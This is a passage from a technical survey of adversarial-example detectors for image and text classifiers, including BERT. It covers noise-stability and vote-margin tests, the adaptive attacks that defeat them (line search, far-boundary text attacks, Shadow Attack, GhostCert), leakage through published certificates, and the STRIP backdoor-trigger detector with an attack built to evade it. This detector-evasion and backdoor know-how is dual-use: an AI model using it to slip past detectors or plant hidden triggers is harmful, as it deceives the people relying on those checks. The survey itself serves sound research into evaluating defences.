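| MNIST, ordinary | OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Smallest-change | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Smallest-change | 0.0% | 2.4% | 51.8% |
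| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | OptMargin | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The detector worked well against OptMargin only when it was trained on OptMargin images. Otherwise, it missed more than half of them on all three networks. It also did poorly on images that a single large gradient step had pushed well past the boundary. Even after training on such images from ImageNet, it missed 41% of them and flagged 39% of clean images, which is little better than guessing.

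Measuring 1,000 directions took up to 70 seconds per image. He et al. did not attack the detector itself, and left open whether an attacker could imitate the distances around a natural image.

### Stable under noise but easy to attack

Yu and colleagues addressed the same weakness differently. An image that keeps its label under random noise because it lies deep inside the wrong class should be hard to move out of that class. Natural images also keep their labels under random noise, but a gradient attack can change those labels in a few steps. A detector could therefore require both properties before accepting an image as natural.

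The first requirement is stability under noise. The detector compares the network's class probabilities h with and without Gaussian noise η:

Δ = Σ_c | h_c(x) − h_c(x + η) |

Unlike a vote, Δ measures changes in confidence. If noise lowers the top label's probability from 1.0 to 0.6, Δ is 0.8 even though the label stays the same. The noise level was 0.1 for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet and 0.01 for a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

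The second requirement is closeness to a boundary. The detector runs PGD on the incoming image and counts the steps needed to change the label to a chosen class (K_t) and to any different class (K_u). For K_t on ImageNet, it takes up to 200 steps and can change each colour value by at most 0.03. It flags the image if Δ, K_t or K_u exceeds its own threshold.

Yu and colleagues claimed that the two requirements conflict for an attacker. In their first experiment, they attacked 1,000 ImageNet images while trying to keep Δ low. After about 100 iterations, the Δ values began to overlap with those of natural images, so the noise test alone no longer worked. At almost the same point, K_t began to rise above its natural range. After 400 iterations, the middle 40% of the K_t values barely overlapped with those of natural images. An attack that ignored the detector produced a low K_t but a high Δ.

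### How the first attack did against both tests

To test the whole detector, they minimised a sum of four losses:

L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ pushes the image into the wrong class. To avoid extreme confidence, it pushes the image's probabilities toward those of the original image with the true and target labels swapped, which is similar to score matching. L₂ averages Δ over noise. L₃ and L₄ are meant to keep K_t and K_u low by rewarding images whose label would change after a single gradient step. Since that step involves a gradient, the attack uses an approximation to differentiate through it.

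The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.1 (an ℓ∞ limit), or about 25 of 255 brightness steps, which often left visible distortion. The table gives detection rates on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 20%. PGD and Carlini–Wagner refer here to the loss used for L₁, and the learning rate sets the size of the attack's updates.

| Attack loss and learning rate | Noise test alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | Combined test |
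|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% |

The combined test always caught at least 49% of the attacks. In the PGD setting with the largest learning rate, the noise test alone caught only 6.6% of the attacks while flagging 20% of clean images. By this measure, the attacked images looked more natural than the clean ones. Feature Squeezing, an earlier detector that compares predictions before and after simplifying the image, caught at most 0.3%.

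A worst-case detection rate of 49% was a clear improvement but a weak signal. Flagging 20% of inputs at random would catch 20% of attacks, so an alarm from the combined test multiplied the odds of an attack by only about 2.5. At a false positive rate of 10%, the worst-case detection rate fell to 26.4%.

The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker, with a worst-case detection rate of 37.4% at a false positive rate of 20%, and 18.7% at 10%. Yu and colleagues argued that the detector did worse because its two assumptions held less well there. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated much less noise, and natural images with fewer coordinates tend to lie further from the boundary. The paper recommended using the detector only where both assumptions hold.

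The detector was also slow, taking about 5 seconds per natural image on either dataset, mostly to compute K_u. The K_u test alone had a detection rate of at most 15.4% against the targeted ImageNet attacks in the table, but Yu and colleagues kept it because they considered it crucial against untargeted attacks.

### Searching the line between two images

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that one attack could minimise four competing losses at once, especially when only the first had an adjustable weight. They looked for a simpler way to find an image that was stable under noise but still close to a boundary.

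They first ran 100 steps of PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial image x′ from the original x. That image was stable but too far from the boundary. They then considered the images on the straight line between the two:

x_α = (1 − α)x + αx′, for α between 0 and 1

The image is the original at α = 0 and the high-confidence one at α = 1, and its label changes somewhere in between. Just past that change the wrong label is still unstable, but it becomes stable as α increases further. The attack needs a value of α at which the label is already stable but a boundary is still near.

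Testing 1,000 evenly spaced values of α sometimes missed a workable image that a finer search could find. It also took several minutes per image, because each check ran the detector's own PGD search. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used a binary search. If an image passed the noise test but needed too many steps, they moved it closer to the boundary. If it needed few steps but failed the noise test, they moved it further away. If it failed both, they made a new x′ and started again.

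The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0% on both. It stayed within the attack limits that Yu and colleagues had set. Every point on the line between x and x′ is at least as close to x as x′ is, so the search never needed a larger perturbation than the PGD attack it started from.

### When a step count measures confidence

Tramèr and colleagues also found a flaw in how the detector counted gradient steps. Standard PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step changes every coordinate by the same amount, and the number of steps gives a rough measure of distance. The code that Yu and colleagues released used the unscaled gradient instead of its sign, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient.

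With the usual training loss, the gradient's length varies widely. It can be about 1 when the top two labels are almost equally likely, but 10⁻⁵ or less when the network is very confident. At a step size of 0.005, a gradient of length 1 would move the image by 0.005 in one step, while a gradient of length 10⁻⁵ would move it by only 0.00001 in 200 steps. An image that the network classifies confidently could therefore exceed the limit on steps even if it lay right beside a boundary, while a less confidently classified image at the same distance passed.

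The same omission affected the attack that Yu and colleagues had used to evaluate the detector. Tramèr and colleagues had become suspicious because, in one setting, the attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time with the PGD loss but over 32% of the time with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points. The gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss varies much less in size, which explains the gap.

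Yu and colleagues told Tramèr and colleagues that leaving out the sign was intentional. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the standard method, since it was meant to measure distance.

### Whether the two requirements really conflict

For nearly every image, the successful attack's line search found an adversarial version that was both stable and close to a boundary. This shows that the conflict between the two properties came from the way the first attack searched.

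The original results already suggested this. In the worst ImageNet setting, 51% of the attacked images passed the combined test, so images that met both requirements were common. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 also cut detection by the noise test from 58.5% to 6.6% and raised detection by the step count from 20.5% to 72.4%. The network, detector and source images were the same each time, so the difference came from the path of the optimisation.

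It is not unusual for an image near a decision boundary to keep its label under random noise. Ford and colleagues showed with a linear classifier that this can happen even when the boundary is flat. An image on the wrong side can be as close to the boundary and as resistant to noise as a natural image on the right side.

A calculation for a 224-by-224 colour image, with noise of σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary, shows how much room this leaves an attacker. An adversarial image 0.4 past the boundary keeps its wrong label on 99.997% of noisy copies. If the coordinates of the perpendicular to the boundary are normally distributed, a single signed gradient step of 0.005 per coordinate would move the image about 1.55 towards the boundary. Every image between 0.4 and 1.55 past the boundary would therefore be stable under noise and still lose its label in one step.

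This calculation covers only the distance to the nearest class. The detector also counts steps to another chosen class, and an image beside the boundary with its original class might still be far from the chosen class. The flat boundary therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker will succeed, but the line search shows that this extra condition offered almost no protection on these two networks.

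Summing the classifier and detector losses is known to weaken attacks on detectors. The attack in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) avoids this by optimizing one objective at a time, or by making the two gradients perpendicular so that progress against the classifier interferes less with progress against the detector. It reduced the accuracy of four other defences to 0% with no detections.

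Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test of whether an attack is strong enough for its failures to be trusted. They keep most of the network but retrain its last layer so that an adversarial input certainly exists within the budget, then run the attack on the altered network. If the defence includes a detector, the detector must also accept that input. In a second test, the attack must instead find an adversarial input that the detector flags, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector. The attacks used in the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this kind of test.

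Tramèr's plausibility check would have been less useful here. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues reported detecting 84% of PGD attacks with a budget of 0.03, at a false positive rate of about 10%. Subtracting the missed attacks and false positives leaves at most 74% accuracy at half that budget, below the 79% that the best classifiers achieved against perturbations of a similar size. The claim was therefore plausible, and only a better attack could show that it was wrong.

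## Text classifiers and adversarial inputs far from the boundary

Gaussian noise shifts every coordinate of an image slightly, but words are discrete and cannot be shifted this way. Defenders of text classifiers therefore make noisy copies of a sentence by masking random words with a placeholder, deleting them or swapping them for synonyms. They then count the labels as before.

Random word masking has no σ, and the attacker's changes have no ℓ2 length, so the Gaussian formulas for vote shares and certified radii don't apply. The vote depends on how many of the attacker's changes survive in each copy and how many are needed to produce the wrong label. Suppose an attacker changed three words and the defender masks each word with probability 0.4. If all three changes are needed, the wrong label gets about 22% of the vote, because a copy keeps all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. If any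 one is enough, it gets about 94%, because a copy loses all three with probability only 0.4³ = 0.064. Making more changes than necessary therefore helps a text attack survive the noise, much as moving an image further past the decision boundary helps an image attack.

Wang, Xiong and He measured this effect on AG News, a set of short news items in four categories (*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, 2021). They altered 1,000 items with TextFooler, which replaces important words with near-synonyms. Masking 40% of the words restored the right label for about half of the altered items and kept accuracy on clean items above 90%. Random synonyms worked better than masks because they preserve more of the meaning.

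The detector makes 25 copies of the text, replacing random words with synonyms, and adds up the class scores. It flags the text if the label with the highest total differs from f(x), so it looks for a different label rather than a narrow vote margin. Against five oblivious attacks on a convolutional network, its average F1 score (the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct) on AG News was 93.2%. Accuracy on clean items fell from 92.1% to 91.3%.

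### A sentence and its votes

*VoteTRANS*, a detector by Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2023), replaces one word at a time and takes a separate vote for each word. In their example, a news item about "a project to test wireless public transport" is in the science and technology category. An attack changed "test" to "tryout" and "wireless" to "radiocommunication", after which the classifier labelled it business.

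| Word replaced | Start of the copy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | project to tryout radiocommunication | Business |
| project | plan to tryout radiocommunication | Business |
| project | task to tryout radiocommunication | Business |
| radiocommunication | project to tryout radio | Science and technology |
| radiocommunication | project to tryout wireless | Science and technology |

The vote on "project" is 2–0 for business, but the vote on "radiocommunication" is 2–0 for science and technology. The detector flags the item because one word's vote disagrees with the original label, and it would also flag a tie. Pooling the four copies would give a 2–2 split and a vote margin of 0, but in a longer text the votes on unaltered words could outweigh the few that reveal the attack.

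On AG News items altered by PWWS, another synonym attack, the detector had an F1 score of 95.2%. Adding the votes of a second classifier raised the F1 score to 96.5%, with a detection rate of 99.2%. Half of the test items were adversarial, so these last two figures imply a false positive rate of about 6%.

### Attacks that continue past the first wrong label

Common text attacks change words until the label flips and then stop, so they usually leave the top two class probabilities close together, just as minimum-change image attacks end near a decision boundary. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) suspected that detectors relied on this closeness. They examined RDE, a leading detector that flags texts in sparsely populated regions of the classifier's internal features. The adversarial texts it caught had a smaller gap between the top two probabilities than the ones it missed.

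They therefore made "far-boundary" attacks, which add one condition to an ordinary attack. The search continues until the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of at least ε:

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and P(f(x*) | x*) ≥ ε

Here x is the original text and x* is the altered one. Yin and colleagues set ε to 0.9 for AG News, Yelp reviews and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), and to 0.7 for SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. They chose these values to make the average confidence on adversarial texts roughly equal to that on clean ones.

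The extra changes made to reach the higher confidence had little effect on the texts' meaning. Paid annotators rated how well 50 texts from each of three attacks preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the extra changes, the average rating fell from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp. Grammatical errors increased only slightly.

The table gives detection rates for TextFooler attacks on BERT, a pre-trained language model, at a false positive rate of 10%. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary attack and the second for the far-boundary version. "Low confidence" flags texts whose highest class probability is low. DIST, a baseline that Yin and colleagues built, compares a text's distances to its neighbours in each class.

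| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% → 31.2% | 95.2% → 82.0% | 73.9% → 66.0% | 56.7% → 26.8% |
| RDE | 62.9% → 31.9% | 96.0% → 71.9% | 72.0% → 31.5% | 46.3% → 43.1% |
| DIST | 64.0% → 20.7% | 94.5% → 66.6% | 73.8% → 54.8% | 37.2% → 27.2% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% → 62.0% | 99.2% → 97.5% | 78.7% → 72.8% | 68.9% → 53.6% |

On far-boundary texts from SST-2, RDE and DIST lost much of their detection power but kept some. RDE's F1 score was 45.0% and DIST's was 26.3%, while random guessing would score about 17% under the same limit of flagging 10% of clean texts. RDE also gave a random adversarial text a more suspicious score than a random clean one 81.5% of the time. Yin and colleagues call the F1 scores worse than random guessing, which they put at 50%, but a coin toss reaches 50% by flagging half of all clean texts.

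On ordinary TextFooler attacks, the low-confidence test beat RDE on three of the four datasets, so RDE's more elaborate analysis added little beyond the classifier's own confidence score. Together with the drop in detection on texts far from the boundary, this suggests that RDE and DIST mostly detected whether a text was near a boundary rather than whether it had been tampered with.

"Far" is also relative. On AG News, the classifier was less confident on 82% of the far-boundary texts than on 90% of clean texts, so the low-confidence test still caught them. High detection rates on that dataset therefore don't show that a detector can work without relying on low confidence.

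### Uncertainty from the text and from the model

Yin and colleagues' own detector, also called ADDMU, combines two measures of uncertainty. The first comes from randomly masked copies of the text. If F_y is the probability of the input's own label y, the data uncertainty over n copies is

DU(x) = (1/n) × Σ [ 1 − F_y(x_i) ]

This resembles one minus the vote share of f(x), but it also reflects drops in confidence that don't change the label. For most datasets, the detector uses 100 copies, 25 at each of four masking rates from 10% to 40%.

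The second measure, model uncertainty, perturbs the network instead of the text. The detector runs the same text through the network ten times, each time switching off a random 20% of the units, and computes the variance of the class probabilities across the runs.

The detector combines the two measures by finding the fraction of clean texts that score at least as high as the input on each one, then multiplying the fractions. An input is more suspicious when the product is smaller. If 5% of clean texts have at least as much data uncertainty as the input and 10% have at least as much model uncertainty, the product is 0.005.

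ADDMU's advantage is clearest when the classifier's confidence does not help detect an attack. On SNLI, the low-confidence test caught 10.2% of far-boundary attacks that introduce typing errors, the same as chance, while ADDMU caught 44.9%. On SST-2, the low-confidence test caught 12.8% of far-boundary BAE attacks, which take replacement words from a language model, while ADDMU caught 51.4%. Perturbing the inputs therefore provided information that the original probabilities did not, though ADDMU still missed about half of these attacks.

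On AG News, data uncertainty, measured by random masking, caught 98.9% of ordinary TextFooler attacks on its own, while model uncertainty alone caught 82.0%. On SNLI, model uncertainty did better, catching 65.1% against 59.6% for data uncertainty. Yin and colleagues suggest that comparing two sentences, as SNLI requires, needs more careful perturbations than random masks.

Some of the misses were not really detection failures, because the classifier had labelled the altered text correctly and its vote should not have looked unusual. When annotators relabelled SST-2 texts altered by BAE, they found that the sentiment had changed in 60% of those that ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. One attack had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen".

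### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors have better reported detection results, mostly against attacks that stop at the first wrong label. The detector in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most similar to the vote method. It masks each word in turn and has a language model fill the gap with three likely words, one per copy. Its score is the fraction of refilled copies whose label differs from f(x), which is one minus the vote share of f(x).

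On AG News with BERT, the F1 score was 98.5% against TextFooler and 94.0% against DeepWordBug, which changes characters. Zhang and colleagues say TextFooler is relatively easy to detect because its texts stay close to the boundary. A second version uses gradients to test only the most important 30% of words, with little or no loss of accuracy. Refilling the gaps matters more, because without it that version's F1 score against PWWS fell from 96.2% to 90.5%.

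A wide margin can still be suspicious under this kind of noise. Suppose an attacker changed three words in a 40-word text, and the label changes only when the detector replaces one of those three. The wrong label then loses 9 of the 120 votes, which leaves a margin of 0.85. A threshold chosen for copies with 40% of their words masked would miss this attack.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) builds on the instability that Bell and colleagues found in images, but measures changes in the network's internal representation instead of its label. Masking a single word moved the representation of an adversarial text about 1.9 times as far as that of a clean one. Masking randomly chosen words gave nearly the same ratio as masking the most important ones, so the instability was not confined to the altered words.

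Their detector learns from adversarial examples and transfers unevenly to other attacks. When trained on DeepWordBug, it had an F1 score of 94.3% on that attack but only 64.9% on BERT-Attack, which substitutes whole words.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of classifier runs to two. A separate language model, trained to spot replaced words, picks the five most suspicious words. The detector masks all five and measures how much the classifier's confidence in its first label changes. Across three datasets and four attacks, the detector caught between 96.3% and 100% of adversarial texts at a false positive rate of 10%.

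Zhu and colleagues say the result is partly because attacks tend to stop just past the boundary. In their three printed examples, the classifier gave the wrong labels probabilities of 0.54, 0.63 and 0.72, compared with at least 0.97 for the original labels. They did not test attacks that go far past the boundary, but their detector finds suspicious words by how badly they fit the context, which doesn't require the text to be near a boundary. If masking removes enough of the attacker's words, a wrong label with a very high probability could even produce a larger drop.

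### Attackers who target the text detector

A far-boundary attack raises confidence on the altered text but is not designed to keep it high on masked copies, so it is still an oblivious attack on ADDMU. An adaptive attacker could also require a high average probability across masked copies, much as image attackers average over Gaussian noise.

Wang and colleagues let attackers target their synonym vote. On AG News, the convolutional network and detector together still correctly labeled 81–89% of attacked texts. FGWS, an older detector that always replaces rare words with common synonyms, fell from 76–80% under oblivious attacks to 43–51% under targeted ones.

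The result for the synonym vote probably overstates its security. One of the five attacks did worse with access to the detector than without it, leaving accuracy at 89.4% instead of 88.1%. An attacker with access can always fall back on the oblivious attack, so the worse result suggests that the attack searched poorly. Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance to the random synonyms, which make it harder for the attacker to find good changes. An attacker who averaged over more draws might avoid much of this difficulty.

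The three newer evaluations used only standard attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would need a text that keeps its wrong label after a language model refills its words, and that the model's knowledge of normal text makes such a text harder to find, but they offer no experiment to support this. The model fills in plausible words, but the classifier may still mislabel the result.

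In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) tested an attacker with the opposite aim of setting off the detector while the classifier stays correct. The attack inserts words next to influential ones, favouring words that raise the detector's score without changing the classifier's label. It needs only the labels and confidence scores of the detector and the classifier.

Rusert tested it on three detectors that perturb the text, across four datasets. Average detection accuracy fell by 62 points for FGWS and by 39 points for both WDR, which removes each word in turn, and UAPAD, which adds a fixed perturbation and checks whether the label changes. The classifiers' average accuracy rose slightly. In the worst case, on sentences from film reviews, FGWS flagged 97% of the altered texts. Those flags correctly indicate that someone changed the text, but they are useless as a sign of a wrong label and could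 lead moderators to stop trusting the detector.

Rusert proposed an extra check of the classifier's confidence, which restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%. But if such a check overrides alarms whenever the classifier is confident, an adversarial input far from the boundary could escape detection.

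## Adversarial images that win the vote by a wide margin

An image attacker can aim for a wrong label that wins nearly every vote under noise, whereas the far-boundary text attacks aimed for a confident wrong label on a single input. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents the Shadow Attack, which targets classifiers that issue a certificate with each label. A smoothed classifier certifies a large radius when the vote margin is wide, so an image that gets a large radius for a wrong label will usually pass a vote-margin test too.

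### Large changes that can look natural

The certificate of a clean image rules out a wrong label only within its radius, so the attacker has to use a perturbation longer than that radius. Such a perturbation can still be hard to see, because ℓ2 length ignores how the changes are arranged. If every value of a 224-by-224 colour image is darkened by 0.03, which is less than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, a viewer would see the same photograph, very slightly darker. That perturbation has length 11.6, while the natural ImageNet photographs in these experiments had an average certified radius of 0.30 at σ = 0.25.

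For each wrong label c, the Shadow Attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

E[ −log F_c(x + δ + η) ] + λ₁ C(δ) + λ₂ TV(δ) + λ₃ D(δ)

where F_c is the probability that the network assigns to c, η is the noise, and the λs are weights. The attack then keeps the best result over all the wrong labels it tried.

The first term is small only if the network classifies nearly every noisy copy as c. Copies not yet classified as c have the largest losses, so they influence the optimisation most. This suits an attacker who wants a near-unanimous vote.

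The other terms keep the image looking natural. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, so penalising it makes the change smooth. A uniform brightening or tint has no total variation, so C limits the average change in each colour channel. D penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue, which pushes the attack to make areas lighter or darker instead of changing their colour. A stricter version of the attack applies the same change to all three channels.

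Ghiasi and colleagues support the claim that the results look natural with example images, not with a test on viewers.

### From certified radii to votes

They attacked smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attack found an adversarial version of every image on which the classifier did not abstain, and the stricter form of the attack succeeded on 98.5% of those images.

The standard certificate calculates a radius by counting every vote not cast for the top label as a vote for the runner-up. A radius R then corresponds to a vote share of Φ(R/σ) and a vote margin of 2Φ(R/σ) − 1. The table applies this conversion to the average radii in the experiments.

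| Dataset | σ | Radius, natural | Radius, attacked | Vote share (margin), natural | Vote share (margin), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.88 (0.76) | 0.97 (0.93) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.88 (0.77) | 0.92 (0.84) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 (0.65) | 0.90 (0.81) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 (0.56) | 0.80 (0.60) |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.88 (0.77) | 0.89 (0.79) |
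| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.89 (0.78) | 0.78 (0.55) |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.85 (0.70) | 0.74 (0.48) |

A detector that flags margins below 0.5 would accept an attacked image with the average radius in six of the seven settings. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold would not help. At σ = 0.50, even an attacked image one standard deviation below the average radius has a margin of 0.69, compared with 0.65 for an average natural image, so any threshold high enough to flag the attacked image would also flag the natural one.

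The ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images have larger radii on average, but at σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00 the attacked images had smaller radii than natural ones. If the radii were normally distributed, a threshold that flags 16% of natural images at σ = 0.50 would flag about 53% of attacked ones, which is a weak signal. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels as targets for each image, so a fuller search might weaken the signal further.

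Training a smoothed classifier on adversarial images did not prevent the attack. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Salman and colleagues trained this way, attacked images had an average radius of 0.65 at σ = 0.50, compared with 0.60 for natural images.

The same approach worked on certificates that involve no voting. CROWN-IBP, another certified defence, calculates how far a change of up to ε in every pixel value could move the network's outputs. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, natural images received a correct label and a certificate 28% of the time on a group of nine small networks and 29% of the time on a group of eight larger ones. Attacked images received a wrong label and a certificate 33% of the time on both groups.

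### Wide margins from smaller changes

Later work reached equally wide margins with much shorter perturbations. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) presents GhostCert, an attack that divides an image into natural regions such as objects and alters only the regions that most influence the label. GhostCert also replaces the Shadow Attack's three penalties with a fixed limit on the perturbation's ℓ2 length.

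In one example, a perturbation of length 4 turned a photograph with a certified radius of 0.40 into an adversarial image with a radius of 1.23. The Shadow Attack needed a perturbation of length 13.28 to reach a radius of 1.14. With the 1,000 votes used in these experiments, the largest certifiable radius at a noise level of σ = 0.50 is 1.23. If the example used that noise level, every noisy copy of the adversarial image received the wrong label, while the original photograph had a vote share of only about 0.79.

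Vo and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each model and noise level. Against an ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused a wrong label for nearly every image, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker had to produce one chosen label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. The strongest defence was DensePure, which removes noise from each copy with a generative model before classifying it. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, GhostCert still succeeded on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the length it was allowed.

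When the attack's length was tightly limited, it often produced a narrow vote instead. At σ = 0.50, targeted attacks of length 2 made a single network abstain on 84% of images, compared with 45% at length 10. Vo and colleagues explain that the attack had left these images near a decision boundary. A margin test would flag them, so limiting the attacker makes narrow votes more likely. A later section contains a proof of when the limit makes them unavoidable.

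They also showed paid viewers two images, one from each attack, and asked which looked more natural. Viewers chose GhostCert's image between 58% and 74% of the time. This test only compares the two attacks, so it doesn't establish that viewers would fail to notice either one.

### A valid certificate for a wrong label

None of these attacks makes a certificate false. If g labels an attacked photograph of a swan "hook" with a radius of 0.38, it returns "hook" for every image within 0.38 of the attacked one. Ghiasi and colleagues call such a certificate "still technically correct", but they object to using it as evidence that the label is right, because g may return the true label just outside the radius, at the original photograph.

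A programming error can produce a false certificate. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found such an error in another group's software. When the network gave every label exactly the same score, the software certified the input as robust to changes of any size. Such an input actually lies on a decision boundary, where the smallest change can alter the label. An attacker with access to the network could find one by gradient descent. Correcting the code removes this vulnerability but does not protect against the Shadow Attack.

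In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues call the general problem "detection without distinction". A certificate shows how close the nearest input with a different label might be, but not whether the input itself is clean or attacked.

Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label a vote share of 0.75. Every input has a vote margin of at least 0.5 and receives a certificate, although most of the labels are wrong. A stable label can be wrong because stability depends only on how the classifier behaves around an input, not on what the input shows.

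The argument concerns what is possible, so it doesn't rule out a statistical link between narrow votes and attacks. Cullen and colleagues allow that radii might help to rank inputs by risk, but they consider a missing certificate the only reliable information a defender can act on. Whether the link exists depends on the attack. Attacks that stop just past the boundary of g produce narrow votes, but the Shadow Attack on CIFAR-10 produced wider margins than natural images did.

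Cullen and colleagues worry most about how people will interpret a certificate. A company that believes its model is guaranteed against adversarial inputs may decide that it needs no other protection. The researchers accept that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but they think the word "guarantee" is likely to produce false confidence, especially among people who do not know the technical limits. A service that displayed a wide vote margin as a sign that an image was safe could produce the same false confidence.

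### What a published margin gives away

Publishing certificates can also help attackers directly. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that reads the certificate at every step and uses it in two ways.

Suppose σ = 0.50 and the service reports vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for an image. The certified radius is 0.64, so the attacker knows that a shorter step cannot change the label and jumps just beyond that distance. Once the label is wrong, the attacker uses the new certificate to shrink the perturbation. If the wrong label has a vote share of 0.7, its radius is 0.26, so the attacker can move almost that far back towards the original image and keep the wrong label. They can repeat this until the radius is close to zero.

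The table compares this attack with PGD at σ = 0.50. The median lengths cover successful attacks only.

| Dataset | Success, with certificates | Success, PGD | Median length, with certificates | Median length, PGD | Median time, with certificates | Median time, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 0.34 s | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.53 s | 2.17 s |
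| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 4.49 s | 51.46 s |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the certificates shortened the perturbations by 7% and 10% at almost the same success rate, and made the attack four to six times faster. The ImageNet comparison is less clear because the new attack failed on more images, and those images may have needed long perturbations.

This attack looks for the shortest perturbation that still gets a certificate, so its images win the vote narrowly and a margin test would catch many of them. But an attacker who can read the margin could stop shortening the perturbation when the margin falls to the detector's threshold.

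Withholding the radius while publishing the vote shares achieves little, since anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from the shares. Even an attacker who has to guess σ can benefit, and in some settings an estimate 50% too high still led to shorter perturbations. Cullen and colleagues therefore advise services to release only the label and keep certificates and vote shares confidential. They left tests of this protection to later work.

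Keeping the margin secret does not stop an attacker who has a copy of the classifier or can train a substitute. A detector that openly rejects inputs also reveals each time whether the margin was above or below its threshold. With enough queries, an attacker could use those answers to find an image that just passes. Secrecy also hides the margin from honest users, such as a doctor who would want to know that the votes on a scan were nearly tied. As a compromise, the position paper suggests showing the model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

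### Hidden triggers reverse the sign

An unusually stable label can be a sign of a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with a network's training so that a secret pattern, the trigger, makes the network give one chosen label to almost any input. Without the trigger, the network works normally. The trigger might be a small square in the corner of an image or a particular pair of glasses on a face.

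Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, detect triggers by blending the incoming image with other images. A clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gets various labels. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, all the blends are labelled 7. Their detector makes N blended copies x₁ to x_N, usually 100, and computes the average entropy of the class probabilities:

H(x) = −(1/N) × Σ_n Σ_c F_c(x_n) log₂ F_c(x_n)

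Entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest when it gives every label the same probability. The detector flags images whose average entropy is too low. Average entropy measures the network's uncertainty on each copy, not disagreement between copies, but blending a clean image tends to produce both.

A detector that flags stable labels needs a much stronger disturbance than the vote-margin test does. Clean images usually keep their labels under moderate Gaussian noise, so the detector would flag most of them. Blending hides so much of a clean image that the image should no longer determine the label. A defender concerned about both threats could run both tests, flagging labels that change under mild noise and labels that survive heavy blending.

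Gao and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images. With a square trigger on MNIST, the detector identified 98.15% of the triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, it identified every one at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

It was less suited to triggers that work only on certain kinds of image. On a network whose trigger affected seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to use the difference.

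Gao and colleagues also attacked their own detector by adding blended triggered images with random labels to the training data. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images now had about the same entropy as clean ones. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten labels, so the defender would know that something was wrong with the network. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) fixes this flaw in the attack by training the network to match the entropies of clean and triggered inputs, so the detector has no useful threshold.

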